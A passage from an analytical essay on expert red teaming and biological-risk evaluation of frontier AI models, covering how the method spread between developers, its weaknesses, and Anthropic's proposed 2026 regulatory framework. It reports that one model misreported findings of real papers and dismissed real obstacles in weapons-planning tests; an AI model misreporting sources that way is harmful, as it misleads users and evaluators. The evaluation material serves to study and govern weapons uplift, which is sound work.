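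The Frontier Red Team, which Anthropic was hiring for when it published the biology findings, took on the later assessments. By March 2025 the team had been through four model releases in about a year. Anthropic described its experts' verdicts as mixed. Some saw that Claude had learned more about parts of weaponization, while others thought its plans had too many critical failures to work from start to finish. The team wanted to test more often and to automate the analysis and reporting as well as the questions. It also argued that the routine made commercial sense because planning tests and thresholds in advance lets a company move faster.

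By late 2025, Anthropic's biological risk assessments had expanded considerably. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten separate biological results, including an uplift trial, expert red teaming, and more red teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The clearest case of another organization copying the method is the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. It has tested Claude in a classified setting for knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. According to Anthropic, the agency adapted approaches the company had developed for other kinds of weapons. The government did this red teaming itself because the information was too sensitive for anyone else.

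The method seems to have spread between companies mainly through shared suppliers. Gryphon served several developers at once, and OpenAI was still using its questions in 2025. Casagrande told Senator Schumer's forum that Gryphon meant its evaluations as tools to help developers keep unsafe models from reaching the public. Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon's assets and taken on its team, later worked with SecureBio and another contractor, Signature Science, to help Anthropic build two long virology tasks. Former Gryphon staff may well have done Deloitte's share, but the system card doesn't name individuals.

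SecureBio has probably done more than any other firm to make the tests alike. Both Anthropic and Reflection AI used its virology test, but Anthropic included the questions with images, while Reflection AI used only the 107 text questions out of 279. Beam's score of 52% and Mythos 5.1's score of 58% therefore aren't directly comparable.

Relying on the same few suppliers also means a flaw in one test can affect several developers. Anthropic said it intends to retire a SecureBio test related to screening DNA orders because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work in a laboratory. Two months later, Reflection AI reported results on another SecureBio test of the same subject and acknowledged the same limitation.

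### Four explanations for the spread

OpenAI was recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about six months before Gryphon started its work. The 2023 exercise seems to have added a fixed list of expert questions covering the whole pathway, which were asked repeatedly and intended for automation. Other companies could have developed even that independently, since a company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a weapon can think of asking weapons experts without an example to follow.

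A lack of expertise at AI companies may help explain why later assessments use the same method, but it only accounts for why a company would look outside, not for what it would ask the outsiders to do. OpenAI also lacked the expertise in 2022 and dealt with that through relatively free-ranging probing. In July 2023, Anthropic pointed to the national security community as a source of expertise, and three years later it still went outside for much of what it needed. Its work on Mythos 5.1 involved specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defense, as well as Frontier Design Group, which helped run a planning exercise. But companies can also hire scientists. Anthropic ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, and its own STEM Fellows took part in the biological red teaming for the first time.

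The White House commitments are a weaker explanation, at least for the method's origin. Anthropic cited them near the top of its July post, but its six-month project was already finished. The commitments listed biosecurity as a subject for testing without specifying a method. They may have made it awkward for the seven signatories to stop testing. Some of the pressure to continue now comes from law. Anthropic's compliance framework, which includes testing by outsiders, is meant to satisfy California's frontier AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

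Automation better explains how the tests reached other companies. Once specialists have written a set of questions, another developer can use it without finding its own virologists. Reflection AI ran SecureBio's tests on 13 models. One set has 96 open questions, each with an expert-written guide to what a good answer must contain and which mistakes count against it. Three language models grade each answer by majority vote. Gryphon was trying to build something similar in 2023.

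Software changes can affect the results when a test is rerun. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably treats differences of this size as unimportant. More importantly, automation can't explain why Anthropic kept the slower human work. Anthropic calls automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and still relies heavily on human judgment for its hardest decision.

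The last explanation is that the method keeps developers in charge. The company picks the experts, decides which version of the model they see, sets the threshold, and chooses what to publish. It can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in its August 2026 risk report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the September system card, found that Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to examine for some other risks, but had disclosed no such independent assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers called this highly concerning.

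No document shows that a wish for control led anyone to choose this method, and Anthropic has let American and British government testers examine its models before release, which is some evidence against that explanation. A developer could also keep control with a method that took much less than months of specialist time. A wish for control better explains why outside experts usually supply the evidence while the developer makes the final judgment.

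None of these is enough alone. Anthropic's policy, which had to be applied to each new model, probably did most to keep the practice going inside the company, and reusable questions did most to spread it elsewhere. "Template" is a fair description of what happened at Anthropic but too strong for Reflection AI, which used outside experts' questions but reported nothing in its biology section like Gryphon's long sessions with the model. The Beam report covers outside red teaming in a separate section.

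### What experts add when models beat them on tests

On many written tests, models now score higher than the experts they are compared with. All 13 open models in Reflection AI's study beat the expert reference score on a test of practical work with human pathogens. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considers notable. When every recent model passes a test, the results are of little use for judging which model would help an attacker most.

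People who work with a model for hours notice things that a score doesn't show. Experts found that Mythos 5.1 wrote optimistic plans, dismissed real obstacles, and readily changed the plans when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some of its calculations were off by a factor of about ten. It almost never invented references, which was an improvement, but it sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, an error that only a reader who knows the field is likely to catch.

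Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists needed for a new weapon, mainly because the model produced few original ideas, had poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that took expertise to find. Written questions rarely expose such failures, and Anthropic based its conclusion largely on the experts' observations.

Experts can also test the model on a harmless problem that resembles a dangerous one. Frontier Design Group formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist and a language model expert, and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other three teams beat one of them on every measure.

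This is relevant to Casagrande's 2023 finding that models could help scientists with subjects outside their training. The evidence would be stronger if some teams had worked without the model. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without it, but they hadn't tried. The specialists noticed a tradeoff in the design that the model had missed, so their knowledge was still useful.

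The small number of experts is the most obvious weakness. Anthropic's critics estimated that fewer than ten may have taken part. Only three rated the model's help with chemistry. Two compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. A median doesn't show that disagreement, and three people are too few to tell which view is unusual.

Anthropic notes that no expert has yet rated one of its models as equal to a world-leading specialist. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the panel. If one in ten suitable experts would give that rating, the chance that a panel of eight includes none of them is 0.9^8, or 43%. The absence of a top rating from a panel that size is therefore only weak evidence that the model is below that level.

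Removing the safeguards can also distort the result. The experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. Anthropic suspects that this version showed some of the weaknesses more strongly than the final one, and is less confident in its assessment as a result. In 2023 the main worry was that refusals would hide what Claude knew, but developers now also have to consider whether a version without refusals is worse in other ways.

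Specialists can easily check a model's answers against what they already know, but even a larger panel would have to guess whether an unfamiliar proposal would work, because nobody is going to build a weapon to find out. Expert judgment may therefore become less reliable just as models reach the level that the threshold for novel weapons is supposed to detect.

The written thresholds also leave a lot of room for interpretation. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The decision depended on whether the model could replace the experts these attackers would otherwise need, rather than only help the attackers a great deal, and specialists could reasonably disagree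 about where to draw that line.

It is uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 meets even the lower threshold, which concerns helping people with basic training. The summary of the September system card states that it does, but the body says that it is hard to be fully confident and that Anthropic treats the model as having the capability as a precaution. The stricter safeguards apply either way.

Anthropic repeated the planning exercise, with different problems, for Mythos 5.2, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, judges estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model was probably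 below the threshold for novel weapons. He wanted to know what number would have put it above the threshold, and was not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

That criticism seems right. The 2023 plan called for deciding how accurate a model must be, and how often, before its answers become dangerous. Three years later, Anthropic has numerical benchmarks for several tests but has published no rule for using them to reach a decision. A company that interprets the results after seeing them can favor itself without meaning to.

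The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment agreed with its conclusion but wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests. They knew of no new automated tests for novel weapons since May 2026. They also thought one existing test might understate what the model can do, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Finally, they suggested that an outside assessor see all of the private evidence and publish a conclusion about the risk, as they said SecureBio had described in a report on one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

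### What Anthropic's 2026 framework would require

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026 and written mainly for the US federal government, proposes making much of this compulsory. Developers of the most capable models would have to test them for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, and answer to a government agency.

The 2023 exercise would have fallen well short of the publication rules. Developers would have to publish a system card with each significantly more capable model, summarizing the test methods, the results and the model's limitations. At least every six months, they would also have to publish a risk report covering all the models they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. A reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a conclusion about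 the level of risk similar to that of someone who had seen everything, but Anthropic's July 2023 post gave too little detail for that.

Companies could still withhold dangerous details and trade secrets, but they would have to say what kind of information they had removed. The framework would therefore not require them to publish a rubric like Gryphon's.

It would also create a role that nobody filled in 2023. Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to start engaging at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review assessing whether the developer's reasoning is sound and its redactions appropriate, and stating whether the evaluator disagrees with the main claims. It could generally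 publish what it liked, except for confidential information.

Anthropic expects that companies would look for a lenient evaluator. It suggests remedies such as having the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Anyone with access to a model version without safeguards would also need security appropriate to that access, a formal requirement similar to the secure interface that the experts used in 2023.

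The framework calls for penalties for companies that fail to run the required tests, and would prohibit materially misleading statements about those tests. It leaves lawmakers to choose how to stop a dangerous release, with options ranging from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the company has corrected the violation. One version would require the agency to go to court first. Amodei's 2023 requests to the Senate left most of these details open.

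The framework requires developers to test for each risk and describe how they did so, but it does not prescribe the 2023 method. Developers would not have to use expert red teaming or run an uplift trial, and could in principle rely on automated questions alone if their evaluator and the agency accepted the result. This flexibility makes sense while the science is changing, but the law would not by itself ensure the controlled comparisons that Casagrande found missing in 2023.

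The rules might not cover some capable models. They would apply only to companies that develop models using more than 10^25 training operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens in its initial training, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Its later training was unusually large and could have brought the total above the threshold, but Reflection AI would still have to meet one of the financial conditions.

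Anthropic accepts that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says that a threshold based on capability might eventually make sense. In its July 2023 post, it urged people to prepare for the release of models that had never undergone frontier threats red teaming. It was particularly concerned about open models, which bad actors could adapt for harmful uses of biology. Under the framework as written, a small company could still release an open model without the required tests.
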